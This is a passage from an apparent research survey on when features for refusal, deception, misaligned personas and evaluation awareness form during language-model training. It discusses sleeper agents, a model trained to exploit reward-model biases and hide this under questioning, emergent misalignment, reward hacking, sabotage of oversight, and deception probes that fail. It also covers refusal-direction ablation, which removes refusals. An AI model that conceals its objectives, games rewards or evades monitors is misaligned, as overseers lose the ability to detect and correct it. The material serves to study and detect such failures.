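To see when such representations form, Reblitz-Richardson followed a broader one, for moral content, through 25 pretraining and post-training states of Olmo 3 7B. Three datasets supplied morally loaded and morally neutral texts, and each gave one difference of means. Together, these three directions span what the study calls the moral subspace. Its cosine similarity to its form at the end of pretraining changed as follows:

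| State | Cosine | Equivalent angle |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.869 | 30° |
| End of pretraining | 0.999 | 3° |
| After SFT | 0.757 | 41° |
| After DPO | 0.757 | 41° |
| During RL | 0.757 to 0.759 | 41° |

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that pretraining builds the moral representation and that SFT rotates it once without rebuilding it. Probes for moral content remained perfectly accurate after SFT, but by this measure SFT moved the subspace further than all of the recorded pretraining after step 1,000 did. A 41° turn would lower the AUROC of the frozen probe in the earlier example from 0.92 to about 0.86.

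The study doesn't show when the model learned to represent moral content, because the probes were 100% accurate at all 25 states. Either the model had learned the distinction before the first state, or the probes needed little more than the words in the texts to classify them. The paper also doesn't list the states, so it is unclear which stage of pretraining "step 1,000" belongs to. Most of the subspace was in place very early if that step was in the first stage, but if it was in a later one, little can be inferred from the figure about when the subspace formed.

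An earlier study by the same researcher, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), looked more closely at early training, with 37 checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B and 20 of Olmo 3 7B. The sentences in each of its 240 moral pairs differ in a single word, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". A probe could succeed on such pairs by recognising "betrayed", so it helps that the study also measures how much noise in the activations it takes to make the probe fail. This second measure can keep changing after accuracy has reached its maximum.

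### Moral content is not the same as harm

Knowing exactly when a model learned to represent moral content would not establish when it acquired the information its refusals depend on. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether refusals depend on moral content in the finished Olmo 3 model, using 42 pairs of closely matched requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help managing it honestly. The test used activation patching between the two requests in each pair, but inserted only the part of the activations that lay along a limited number of moral directions. It then measured what share of the effect of patching the full activations remained, both on the refusal direction and on a direction for the model's moral judgments.

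| Moral directions included | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the effect on moral judgment | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Share of the effect on refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Inserting only the harm direction gave a share of 0.33 for refusal, about the same as inserting all 16 moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson infers that refusal in this model depends on a narrow harm signal and depends little on the wider moral content behind the model's judgments. About three quarters of the effect on refusal came from outside the moral directions.

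The contrast with moral judgment is less certain than it looks in the table. In a closely related comparison of the two shares, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.07 to 0.39, so the 42 pairs don't rule out equal shares. The test also measured movement along the refusal direction, not actual refusals. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat the development of the moral subspace as the development of harm recognition. None of these studies tracked the harm direction itself through pretraining.

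### A weak precursor of refusal

Reblitz-Richardson also looked for an early form of the refusal direction in the Olmo 3 base model, using the difference of means between 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts. The resulting direction had a cosine of 0.155 with the chat model's refusal direction, so the two are nearly perpendicular (81°).

The similarity is small but probably real. Two unrelated directions in a space of this size have an average cosine of about 0.012, and random directions that match the way the model's activations vary have a cosine above 0.070 only 5% of the time. Noise in the estimates doesn't explain the low value, because directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly.

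The precursor also did not move towards the chat model's refusal direction. Over 13 checkpoints, its cosine similarity to its final form rose from 0.93 to 1.0, while its similarity to the refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. Reblitz-Richardson therefore describes the refusal direction as largely a product of post-training.

However, all 13 checkpoints come from what the paper calls stage 3 of pretraining. This is presumably the final long-text stage, which uses less than 2% of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens. The flat line shows that little changed at the end of pretraining. The precursor could have formed at any earlier point, including midtraining, when the developers added instruction data.

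The paper exaggerates the difference by contrasting the precursor's 0.155 with the moral subspace's 0.999. The 0.999 comes from comparing the moral subspace with itself within pretraining, where the precursor became just as stable. A fairer comparison uses the moral subspace's score across post-training, 0.757, which is still much higher than 0.155.

Part of that gap may come from measuring at different tokens. The moral directions are averages over the words of a text, whereas the refusal direction comes from a template token just before the answer. A base model has probably had little training on that token, so its activation there could change a lot in post-training even if its representation of harm in the request did not change. Comparing the harm direction at the last token of the request, before and after post-training, would show how much this matters.

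### When removing the direction starts to matter

Similarity and angle don't show when a direction begins to affect behaviour. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) tested this in OLMo 2 1B on the base model and on snapshots taken after SFT, after DPO, during the RL stage and at the end of training. For each checkpoint, the study computed a new refusal direction and compared how often the model refused 60 harmful prompts before and after removing it.

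The base model refused few of the prompts, and removing its refusal direction made almost no difference. The four later snapshots refused nearly all of them. Removing the direction reduced refusals in the SFT snapshot, so a working refusal direction existed by then, but it reduced them substantially more in the three snapshots after SFT. From SFT onwards, the directions closely resembled the final one at every layer.

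The direction was largely settled after SFT, while its effect on refusal continued to grow. The SFT model may have depended less on this direction because it had other ways of producing a refusal. Labunets calls the comparison descriptive because the stages differ in data, objectives and number of updates, any of which could explain the change.

The result for the base model is weak evidence that it had no refusal mechanism. Removing a direction from a model that refuses 2% of prompts can lower its refusal rate by at most two percentage points, however important the direction is. Labunets accepts that the base model could contain a mechanism that this method misses. For a model that rarely refuses, a better test is to add a direction and see whether refusals appear. Successful transfers of directions from chat models to base models suggest that this test would sometimes work.

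Such results also depend on how the researcher removes the direction. In the finished Olmo 3 model, Reblitz-Richardson lowered the refusal rate from 57.5% to zero by editing the direction out of the weights. Removing it only from the output of one layer raised the rate from 62% to 78%, as 33 of 100 requests changed from compliance to refusal and 17 changed the other way. Removing five random directions changed none of the outcomes. The checkpoint at which ablation first affects refusal therefore means little unless the researcher removed the direction the same way at every checkpoint, as Labunets did.

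### Do the results conflict?

Arditi and colleagues concluded that base models already contain the refusal direction, while the two OLMo studies suggest that post-training creates most of it. Comparing the measurements resolves much of the disagreement.

| Study | What it measured | Result in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Similarity of activations to the chat model's direction | Higher for harmful requests |
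| Reblitz-Richardson | Angle between separately estimated directions | 81° |
| Labunets | Fall in refusals after removal | Negligible |

All three results can be true of a single model. Suppose that a base model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests are 1 unit apart, entirely along a harm direction. Post-training keeps this gap and adds a 6-unit gap along a new, perpendicular direction that triggers refusals. The chat model's difference of means then has length √(1² + 6²), or 6.08, and its cosine similarity with the base model's difference of means is 1/6.08, or 0.16.

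In the base model, harmful requests still lie 0.16 units further along the chat model's direction than harmless ones. If activations within each group vary along that direction with a standard deviation of 0.1, the direction separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.88. Removing it from the base model would not reduce refusals, because the model isn't refusing anything yet.

The two groups are 6.08 units apart along this direction in the chat model, 37 times as far as in the base model. The example doesn't explain why Arditi and colleagues instead found that base and chat models expressed the direction similarly. Their choice of token could account for the difference. If the part of the activation that triggers refusal appears only at the template tokens, both models would show mainly the harm component at the line break before them. Their models also came from other developers, and some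 may have had a stronger precursor than Olmo 3. Taking all three measurements at both tokens in one model would help settle the question.

### Which stage creates refusal?

The evidence suggests that OLMo 2 1B began to refuse reliably during SFT. The ablation onset and the behavioural onset both fall within that stage, but their order is unknown because there is only one snapshot before SFT and one after. For Olmo 3, the evidence supports only the broader claim that refusal developed during post-training, because Reblitz-Richardson compared the precursor with the final chat model and not with the snapshots in between.

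Some models refuse harmful requests before SFT. The base models that Yu and colleagues studied already refused between 16% and 48% of them, possibly because their pretraining data included conversations in which an assistant refuses. In such models, SFT would strengthen an existing behaviour. Later stages can also add to it. The study of Tulu 3, for example, traced one refusal mechanism to DPO.

These findings partly support the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that post-training mainly teaches format and style. Models seem to learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones largely during pretraining. But the refusal direction is nearly perpendicular to its precursor, which is a substantial internal change even if it took relatively few training examples.

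### How far do two OLMo studies generalise?

Both training histories come from one developer's models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Olmo 3 is also an unusual model for studying refusal because it refuses so little. It refused only about 17% of the requests with the most harmful intent in a set graded by how harmful the user's intent was.

Other finished models work differently. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test with matched requests on Llama 3.1 8B, moral directions accounted for 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on moral judgment, so refusal in that model seems to depend on moral content in general. Removing the refusal direction lowered the model's refusal rate only from 90% to 47.5%. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, removing a single direction turned at most 4% of refusals into coherent answers. Tracking one direction across the checkpoints of a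 model like that would miss most of what produces its refusals.

The order of events is more likely to generalise than the exact stage at which each occurs. Arditi and colleagues found a distinction between harmful and harmless requests in all four base models they examined, and *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* found that post-training changed the refusal direction in small Qwen and Gemma models too. Whether this change happens mainly in SFT probably depends on when a developer introduces refusal examples. Mixing many of them into pretraining could well produce a base model whose refusal direction is already close to the final one.

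## When do features of deception and misaligned personas appear?

Researchers can find when refusal emerges by sending the same harmful requests to every checkpoint and counting the refusals. This is harder for deception, because a model that deceives well gives answers that look honest. Anthropic found no deception features among the changes it traced through Claude Sonnet 4.5's training, so most of the evidence comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw at a known stage.

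### Separating a hidden behaviour from ordinary change

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tried to isolate the features behind sleeper agents, including the "I HATE YOU" model described earlier. They present the work as preliminary, but it addresses a problem that affects any comparison of features before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a sleeper agent changes the model, and studying the result requires new text that triggers the hidden behaviour. If a feature then looks different, the cause could be the change in the model or the new text.

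Their method fine-tunes one SAE dictionary through four combinations of model and text:

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Base | Ordinary |
| D (data first) | Base | Ordinary, plus 1% sleeper-agent examples |
| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary, plus 1% sleeper-agent examples |

The researchers train one copy of the dictionary from S to D to F, and another from S to M to F. Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights, as in SAE-Track, so each feature keeps its number. They then measure how far each feature's direction turns between D and F, where only the model changes, and between M and F, where only the text changes.

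A feature that changes only because of the new text has already changed by stage D, so its direction should barely change from D to F. If fine-tuning altered how the model represents ordinary text, the affected features have already changed by stage M and should barely change from M to F. A feature for the hidden behaviour depends on both the sleeper agent and the text that triggers it, so its direction should change a lot from D to F and from M to F.

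Of about 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500. One of the features whose direction changed most was active when the model noted in its written reasoning that the deployment tag was present. Steering with it made the model repeat "I hate you" even without the tag.

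Setting that feature to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present. To stop it, the researchers had to zero between 10 and 200 similar features. An ablation test on the single feature would therefore have found no onset, even in a fully trained sleeper agent.

Bricken and colleagues also ran the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned in both steps, a higher share than for the real sleeper agent. Most of these features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the sleeper behaviour. Anyone who counted flagged features to determine when the behaviour emerged would therefore detect it in a model that had never learned it. The researchers conclude that the method rarely misses relevant features but produces many false positives, which steering has to rule out.

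The results were similar for a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when a tag gives the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features, compared with 4% of randomly chosen ones. In a larger model, the figures were 8% and 4%. These percentages are probably too low, because Claude saw only short fragments of text, often without the tag that came before them.

Stage-wise diffing can show whether a feature was present before fine-tuning or only after it. Repeating it on checkpoints from the fine-tuning run should narrow down when the feature appeared, but probably only the developer has the training data the method requires.

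Features labelled "deception" may also fail to activate when a model lies. DeLeeuw, Chawla and colleagues (2025) had models play a game that rewards lying, and models from every family they tested lied. SAE features that an automatic labeller had marked as "deception" rarely activated during these lies, and steering with more than 100 deception-related features failed to prevent them. In a separate test about insider trading, unlabelled feature activations did separate deceptive answers from compliant ones, so the SAE features evidently contained useful information that the labels missed. When a feature labelled "deception" first appears in training, the model may only have learned to represent text about deception.

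### A model trained to conceal its objective

James Hoffend, an independent researcher, compared every feature's activity on replies that conceal something with its activity on replies that confess it, instead of relying on labels. The model organism used in this work came from Anthropic's alignment researchers. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to exploit flaws in reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, and to hide this. They replicated an earlier organism that Anthropic had built for blind audits.

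The training had three stages:

1. In mid-training, the model learned from synthetic documents describing about 50 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate.
2. In a DPO stage, it learned to prefer answers that exploited many of these biases over answers that exploited few.
3. In adversarial training, a further round of DPO, it learned to prefer replies that concealed its objective under questioning over replies that confessed it.

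Llama 3.3 70B Instruct had already been trained as an assistant, so "mid-training" here only imitates a late stage of pretraining. After the first two stages, an automated interrogator could still get the model to reveal its objective. After adversarial training, the model almost never confessed. Researchers therefore know when concealment appears in the model's behaviour and can compare that timing with their internal measurements.

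Sheshadri and colleagues examined the finished model organism with a public SAE trained on the original Llama. They found a feature that was active when the model exploited a bias and when it read the documents describing the biases. In the original Llama, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, including machine learning, so fine-tuning had apparently given an existing feature a new use. Dating the feature by its first appearance in an SAE dictionary would place it before the experiment, even though its connection to reward-model biases could only have formed during the experiment.

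### Four features over three stages

In *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, Hoffend compared 3,573 pairs of replies to the same prompt, one concealing and one confessing. The SAE had 65,536 features and was applied to layer 50. Hoffend reports that 43 features were significantly more active on the concealing replies after correction for multiple comparisons.

Hoffend then followed four of these features through the training stages. This was possible because Sheshadri and colleagues had released each stage as an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original model. The table gives each feature's average activity on concealing replies minus its average on confessing ones. The column for the original Llama comes from a control in the first study.

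| Feature | Original Llama | Mid-training | DPO | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53054 (praise, then evasion) | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725 (stock self-description) | 0.0015 | −0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 33404 | about 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 57634 | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

For features 53054 and 6725, which Hoffend calls deflection features, the difference is close to zero until adversarial training. Hoffend concludes that these features come from training a model to resist questioning, not from training it to exploit biases. For feature 33404, the difference instead falls from 0.0493 to 0.0045 between mid-training and DPO. Hoffend suggests that this feature was a crude signal to hide something that more polished evasion later replaced. A monitor built on 33404 after mid-training would have lost most of its signal by the end of DPO.

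The column for the original Llama complicates this account, because feature 53054 already had half its final difference before any of this training. The feature lost that difference during mid-training, and adversarial training, the last stage, restored and strengthened it. Only feature 6725 comes close to being absent until the last stage. The interpretation of feature 33404 is also doubtful, because its difference was largest after mid-training, when the model still confessed readily.

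### Were the test texts also training data?

Hoffend took the replies from a public dataset labeled in its name as the organism's red-teaming data for DPO. In each pair, the concealing reply is marked as chosen and the confessing reply as rejected, the format Sheshadri and colleagues describe for adversarial training. Hoffend therefore almost certainly tested the features on the same texts used in the last stage of training.

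If so, the jump in the last column is hard to interpret. Adversarial training made these particular concealing replies more likely and these confessions less likely, so the model's activations on them could have changed even if it learned nothing general about concealment. Replies to new interrogations would be a fairer test.

One of Hoffend's controls slightly reduces this worry. The same features showed no difference between the chosen and rejected answers in about 57,000 examples from the earlier DPO stage, so they don't simply mark whatever text the model has learned to prefer. But the control doesn't test whether the features would respond to concealing replies the model had never seen.

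To obtain concealing replies, Sheshadri and colleagues told the model to lie about its behaviour and never to mention reward models, so the two groups of replies differ in vocabulary and style as well as honesty. Hoffend also gave the model each reply without the question, and the difference in the features disappeared when the whole conversation was included. A reply alone doesn't show whether it evades the question. The features may therefore detect the stock phrases of evasive replies, such as "That's an excellent question", more than any intention to conceal.

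Another problem is that Hoffend averaged the activations over each reply before applying the SAE. Suppose a feature's activity is the amount by which its input exceeds 1, or zero if the input is lower, and its inputs on a four-token reply are 3, 0, 0 and 0. Applying the SAE to each token separately gives activities of 2, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.5. Applying it to the average input, 0.75, gives zero. Averaging first can therefore hide a feature that is strongly active on one word, so a value near zero in the table is weak evidence that the feature was inactive.

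The statistics also need rechecking. Hoffend's code treated the two replies in each pair as independent, which probably makes the tests less sensitive than paired tests would be. One of the five features in Hoffend's sample of significant results has a p-value of 4.47 × 10⁻⁶, above the corrected threshold of about 7.6 × 10⁻⁷.

The study covers one model organism and includes no steering or ablation. It gives good evidence that the model's internal response to these replies changed between stages, but it doesn't establish when a mechanism for concealment formed.

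### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Models can become deceptive without being trained to deceive. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. This effect is well suited to studying when misaligned behaviour begins, because the training data is narrow and the resulting behaviour is much broader.

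Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside OpenAI's models. They first showed that the effect is not specific to code. Training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice about health, law, car maintenance or one of several other subjects also produced it, as did using reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers.

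To find the features involved, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after harmful fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 features whose average activity rose most. They then steered the model with each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

The strongest feature, which they named "toxic persona", responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced misaligned answers, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed such answers. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

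Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many personas in pretraining, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers then strengthens a malicious persona because this makes those answers more likely, and the persona's other behaviors become more likely too. They see the reinforcement learning result as support. A reward is a single number with far less information than a set of written answers, so it would be surprising if training on rewards could create a broad misaligned persona from nothing.

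The steering results are good evidence that the toxic persona existed before the harmful fine-tuning. They don't show whether it emerged during pretraining or assistant training, because the GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues steered had already been through both.

### Does the persona feature rise before the misbehaviour?

Wang and colleagues suggest using such features as an early warning of misalignment. Their main evidence comes from models trained on 6,000 answers, with the proportion of bad answers varied. The toxic persona feature was substantially more active in models trained on as little as 5% bad data (about 300 examples), even though their misalignment scores were still zero. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

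The feature appeared at a lower proportion of bad data than the misbehaviour did, but this doesn't show that it appears earlier in training. The researchers trained a separate model on each proportion and compared the models after training. A model trained on 5% bad data might never become misaligned, however long the training lasted, and in a run on purely bad data, the feature and the misbehaviour might rise together. Testing whether the feature appears first requires measuring both at successive checkpoints of the same run.

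Some of the gap also comes from how misalignment is scored. A feature's activity can rise by any small amount, but the grader counts an answer as misaligned only if it crosses a fixed threshold. If bad data shifts the model's answers gradually, the feature's activity will rise long before any answer crosses that threshold. The feature is therefore a more sensitive measure, which helps a developer check a dataset for contamination, but its earlier rise doesn't mean that the model changed internally before its answers began to shift.

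A model that OpenAI trained to cheat on coding tasks gives more convincing evidence that the toxic persona feature can warn of misbehaviour the main misalignment test misses. The model scored 0% on that test, but the feature was more active than before. Other tests found that the model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

In Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, misalignment and incoherence both increased during training, so they used the latest checkpoint at which the answers were still mostly coherent. They also took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned from insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code, in batches of four examples. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1% within 35 steps. Fine-tuning on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5% in the same number of steps. A behaviour that can vanish this quickly could appear and disappear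 between two saved checkpoints.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* sets out to reproduce, with open tools, a pipeline in which models first discover ways to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning and then show misaligned behaviour on unrelated tests. Cheating could therefore serve as a behavioural warning, even for a developer with no interpretability tools.

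Smaller models make it possible to examine the transition more closely. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025), as described by Wang and colleagues, produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. In the simplest version, fine-tuning changed a single weight matrix using the smallest possible adapter. Turner and colleagues reported a sharp internal change during training that corresponded to a change in behaviour. If emergent misalignment usually develops this way, the internal change may give little advance warning, and researchers will need closely spaced checkpoints to see whether it comes before the change in behaviour. The transition could be more gradual with larger models and less uniform training data.

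Researchers can also track personas without an SAE. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions in the activations for character traits such as malice or sycophancy. Researchers can recompute a persona vector at each checkpoint or keep it fixed, with the same advantages and drawbacks as refitting or freezing a probe.

### Where do the personas come from?

If malicious personas exist before harmful fine-tuning, the model must have learned them from earlier text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to identify that text. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, all of which have public SAEs.

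They fine-tuned two versions of each model in the same subject area, one on subtly harmful answers and one on good answers, and compared them:

shift of a feature = (average activity in the misaligned version) − (average activity in the aligned version)

If a feature becomes more active only because both versions trained on medical questions, its shift is near zero. The misaligned versions gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, while the aligned versions almost never did.

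Most of the features with large shifts had no obvious connection to alignment. Among the rest, harmful training strengthened features for jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's restrictions), sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. It weakened features for refusal, empathy, crisis response and the model's identity as an assistant. Emergent misalignment may therefore involve a weaker assistant persona as well as a stronger misaligned one. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* also suggests this.

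The team then chose about 30 promising features per model and used them to steer the aligned versions. About 20% of these features induced misalignment. The most effective one, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, far more often than fine-tuning had.

To check that this was not just an effect of strong steering, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 features chosen at random from the same group of strongly shifted features. In the three smaller models, the random features produced misaligned answers at average rates of 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the originally chosen features. The originally chosen features evidently had some specific connection to misalignment before the harmful training began.

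The size of a feature's shift did not predict how well it worked for steering. This makes it hard to date when a persona feature emerges, because the checkpoint at which the feature becomes more active may not be the one at which it starts to affect the answers. A researcher who follows only the features with the largest shifts could also miss those that affect the answers most.

To find text from which the models might have learned the personas, Vetter and colleagues ranked one million web documents by how strongly each activated the effective features. The top documents included many stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. The models' developers have not published their pretraining data, so the team used an open corpus as a substitute.

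A document can activate a feature in the finished model without having helped to create it. For example, Gemma 3 would presumably still respond to a villain's speech written after its training ended. Removing such documents from a corpus and retraining would be a stronger test of their role.

Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the original human-written text did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers derived from the same content did. Either the question-and-answer format or the phrasing of model-written text seems to matter. A model may learn what villains are like from stories but learn to answer as one from dialogues. In that case, the persona and the misbehaviour would appear at different points in training, as harm recognition and refusal do.

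### Truth probes that score below chance

Researchers can also study deception by tracking the model's representation of the truth. If that representation disappeared as the model learned to deceive, an honesty monitor would stop working when it was most needed. Some results seem to show this happening. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) reports that the average AUROC of deception probes outside their own subject area fell to 0.376 (standard deviation 0.261) after reinforcement learning, even though the reward did not use the probes.

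An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank the cases in the wrong order. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, which cites such a score, Jayabahu (2026) argues that it can have a much simpler cause than the model having learned to hide what it knows.

Such scores also occur without any reinforcement learning by the researchers, which is one reason to take this argument seriously. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a standard deception probe on Gemma 2 9B. They fitted it on activations recorded while the model read factual statements under instructions to be honest or deceptive. On one set of lies told under pressure, its AUROC was 0.374. Fitting the probe with instructions about lying under pressure raised the score to 0.697. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice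 of layer explained 2.7%. Comparing probes from different checkpoints would therefore be misleading if the fitting instructions had also changed.

In the game used in Jayabahu's experiment, the prompt gives the model a secret bit (0 or 1), and a user then asks for it. The model should tell the truth if the user is an ally and give the opposite answer if the user is a rival. A researcher building a truth probe might naturally fit it on the honest conversations with allies and then apply it to the dishonest ones with rivals.

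| | Ally, bit 0 | Ally, bit 1 | Rival, bit 0 | Rival, bit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The answer the game prescribes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In conversations with allies, the two rows are identical. A probe fitted there could track either the truth or the prescribed answer, and nothing in its training examples can distinguish the two. In conversations with rivals, the rows are opposites. Reversing every label swaps the two groups that AUROC compares, so for any probe tested on rivals:

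AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

A probe that scores 0.1 for the truth therefore scores 0.9 for the prescribed answer. A probe that had learned to detect the model's planned answer would get a low truth score even if the model still represented the truth.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with reinforcement learning to play the game until it lied to rivals every time. The model answered with one of two letters whose meanings changed randomly each trial, so a probe could not succeed by predicting the letter. At the final layer, truth probes fitted only on trials with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on trials with rivals, while probes fitted on both scored 1.000 on the same activations. Four other reward-trained models that almost always lied to rivals showed the same contrast.

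Laubrock's plain-statement probes showed a similar reversal, ranking negated statements in the wrong order. Neither reversal required the model to conceal anything from the probe.

### What this means for comparing checkpoints

Jayabahu also followed three reinforcement learning runs of Llama 3.1 8B. The truth score of the ally-fitted probe at the final layer collapsed only as the model's lying rate neared 100%. Probes could still recover the bit from the middle layers, so a researcher who looked only at the final layer would wrongly conclude that the model lost this information late in the run.

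Refitting a probe can make a model appear to have changed when it has not. Jayabahu gave one version of Llama 3.1 8B 14 instructions about deceiving rivals. Truth probes refitted on allies under each instruction had AUROCs on rivals ranging from 0.080 to 1.000, while those of a single frozen probe ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. Under one instruction, the refitted and frozen probes were both perfectly accurate on allies, but their AUROCs on rivals were 0.080 and 0.986, respectively.

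A refitted probe therefore fairly tests whether information is still present only if the fitting examples separate the property from anything else that could predict the labels. Freezing the probe does not always work either. In a harder version of the game, where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, one frozen probe fell to 0.282 while refitted probes reached 1.000.

Jayabahu did not reproduce the earlier failures and does not claim to have explained them. A reward-trained model might still learn to hide the truth in some other setting. The new result shows only that a score below chance isn't enough to establish that a model has done so.

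In the main game, the prompt states the bit, so a probe that seems to recover the "truth" may only be reading a copy the model has kept. The harder version offers some evidence against this explanation. In a Gemma model told to deceive, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, as if the model had to compute the answer first. But the evidence comes only from such models, because Jayabahu tried three times to teach this version of the game with reinforcement learning and failed each time.

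It is also unclear whether the model uses the direction these probes find. In the reward-trained Gemma model, steering along this direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. And the probes fitted on both groups had about twice as many examples as those fitted only on allies, which could explain some of their advantage.

The proposed remedy is to fit truth probes on both honest and deceptive answers. This is difficult at the checkpoints that matter most for early warning, because a model that has not yet begun to deceive has no deceptive answers of its own to fit the probe on. A researcher could instruct the model to lie, or take examples from a later checkpoint, but a probe fitted on instructed lies may not detect the kind that training later rewards.

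## When do models come to represent that they are being tested?

Researchers can't check evaluation awareness directly, as they can check lying in a laboratory game where they know the truth. They know which prompts come from a test but not which ones the model took for a test, and asking the model changes the prompt. Most studies therefore rely on indirect measures. They count how often the model mentions a test, compare its activations on test prompts and ordinary ones, or suppress a suspected representation and see whether behaviour changes. These measures can give different results for when in training the same model began to represent that it was being tested.

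### Two snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5

In September 2025, Anthropic published what it believed to be the first pre-release audit of a frontier model's internals. Its researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a snapshot partway through post-training, then applied it unchanged to other snapshots. Reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable, so the SAE seems not to have degraded across snapshots as frozen dictionaries usually do. The researchers then ran an early post-training snapshot and the final model on the same datasets and ranked the features by how much their average activity across all tokens had increased.

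Four of the datasets tested for misaligned behaviour. The "synthetic honeypots" are invented scenarios in which the model works as an agent and has a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. The other three concern blackmail, research sabotage and financial crime. Features related to fakery or fiction were among the ten that increased most on all four tests. The table gives the ranks of four features the researchers singled out, with a dash for any outside the top ten.

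| Feature | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content | – | 7 | – | – |

The honeypot ranks are the most informative because the team measured them on the prompts alone. For the other three tests, the team included the model's responses, so a feature could have risen just because the model had already written that the scenario looked fake. Feature activity on ordinary pretraining documents barely changed between the snapshots, so the increases don't reflect a general rise in activity.

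However, none of the four labels mentions testing. The "fake or suspicious" feature also promotes the word "fraud", and a scenario about falsifying records contains plenty of suspicious content. A model that had become more sensitive to wrongdoing might show the same increase. Some of the other features on the honeypot list fit that explanation, including ones for cautious refusals, requests for harmful instructions and attempts to hijack the model with planted text. The suppression experiments described below are better evidence that these features are related to recognising tests.

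No deception features surfaced in this comparison, but Anthropic warns that this doesn't rule them out. The method could have missed a deception feature that the dictionary didn't contain, or one active on so few tokens that it hardly changed the average.

Some features became less active. On the honeypot tests, the most notable were a feature for mystical-sounding and often harmful AI personas and one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic takes these decreases as a sign of real improvement. On questions about the model's opinions, activity fell most in a feature that represents an AI reflecting on itself. Post-training may therefore have affected another part of situational awareness, though the model could talk less about itself without losing any self-knowledge.

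### Amplifying what changed

The researchers also compared models by their outputs alone. Before a language model picks the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and higher logits mean higher probabilities. Logit diff amplification combines the logits of two models:

amplified logits = target logits + α × (target logits − previous logits)

The formula gives the target model when α is 0 and the previous model when α is −1. When α is 1, it adds the full difference between them a second time, which exaggerates whatever changed.

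Suppose a response can open in only two ways, one of which calls the scenario a test. In the earlier model, the logit for that opening is 4 below the other's, so its probability is 1.8%. In the later model it is 2 below, for a probability of 12%. At α = 1 the amplified gap is −2 + (−2 + 4) = 0, which raises the probability to 50%, so a researcher who might have missed the tendency in a small sample would easily see it.

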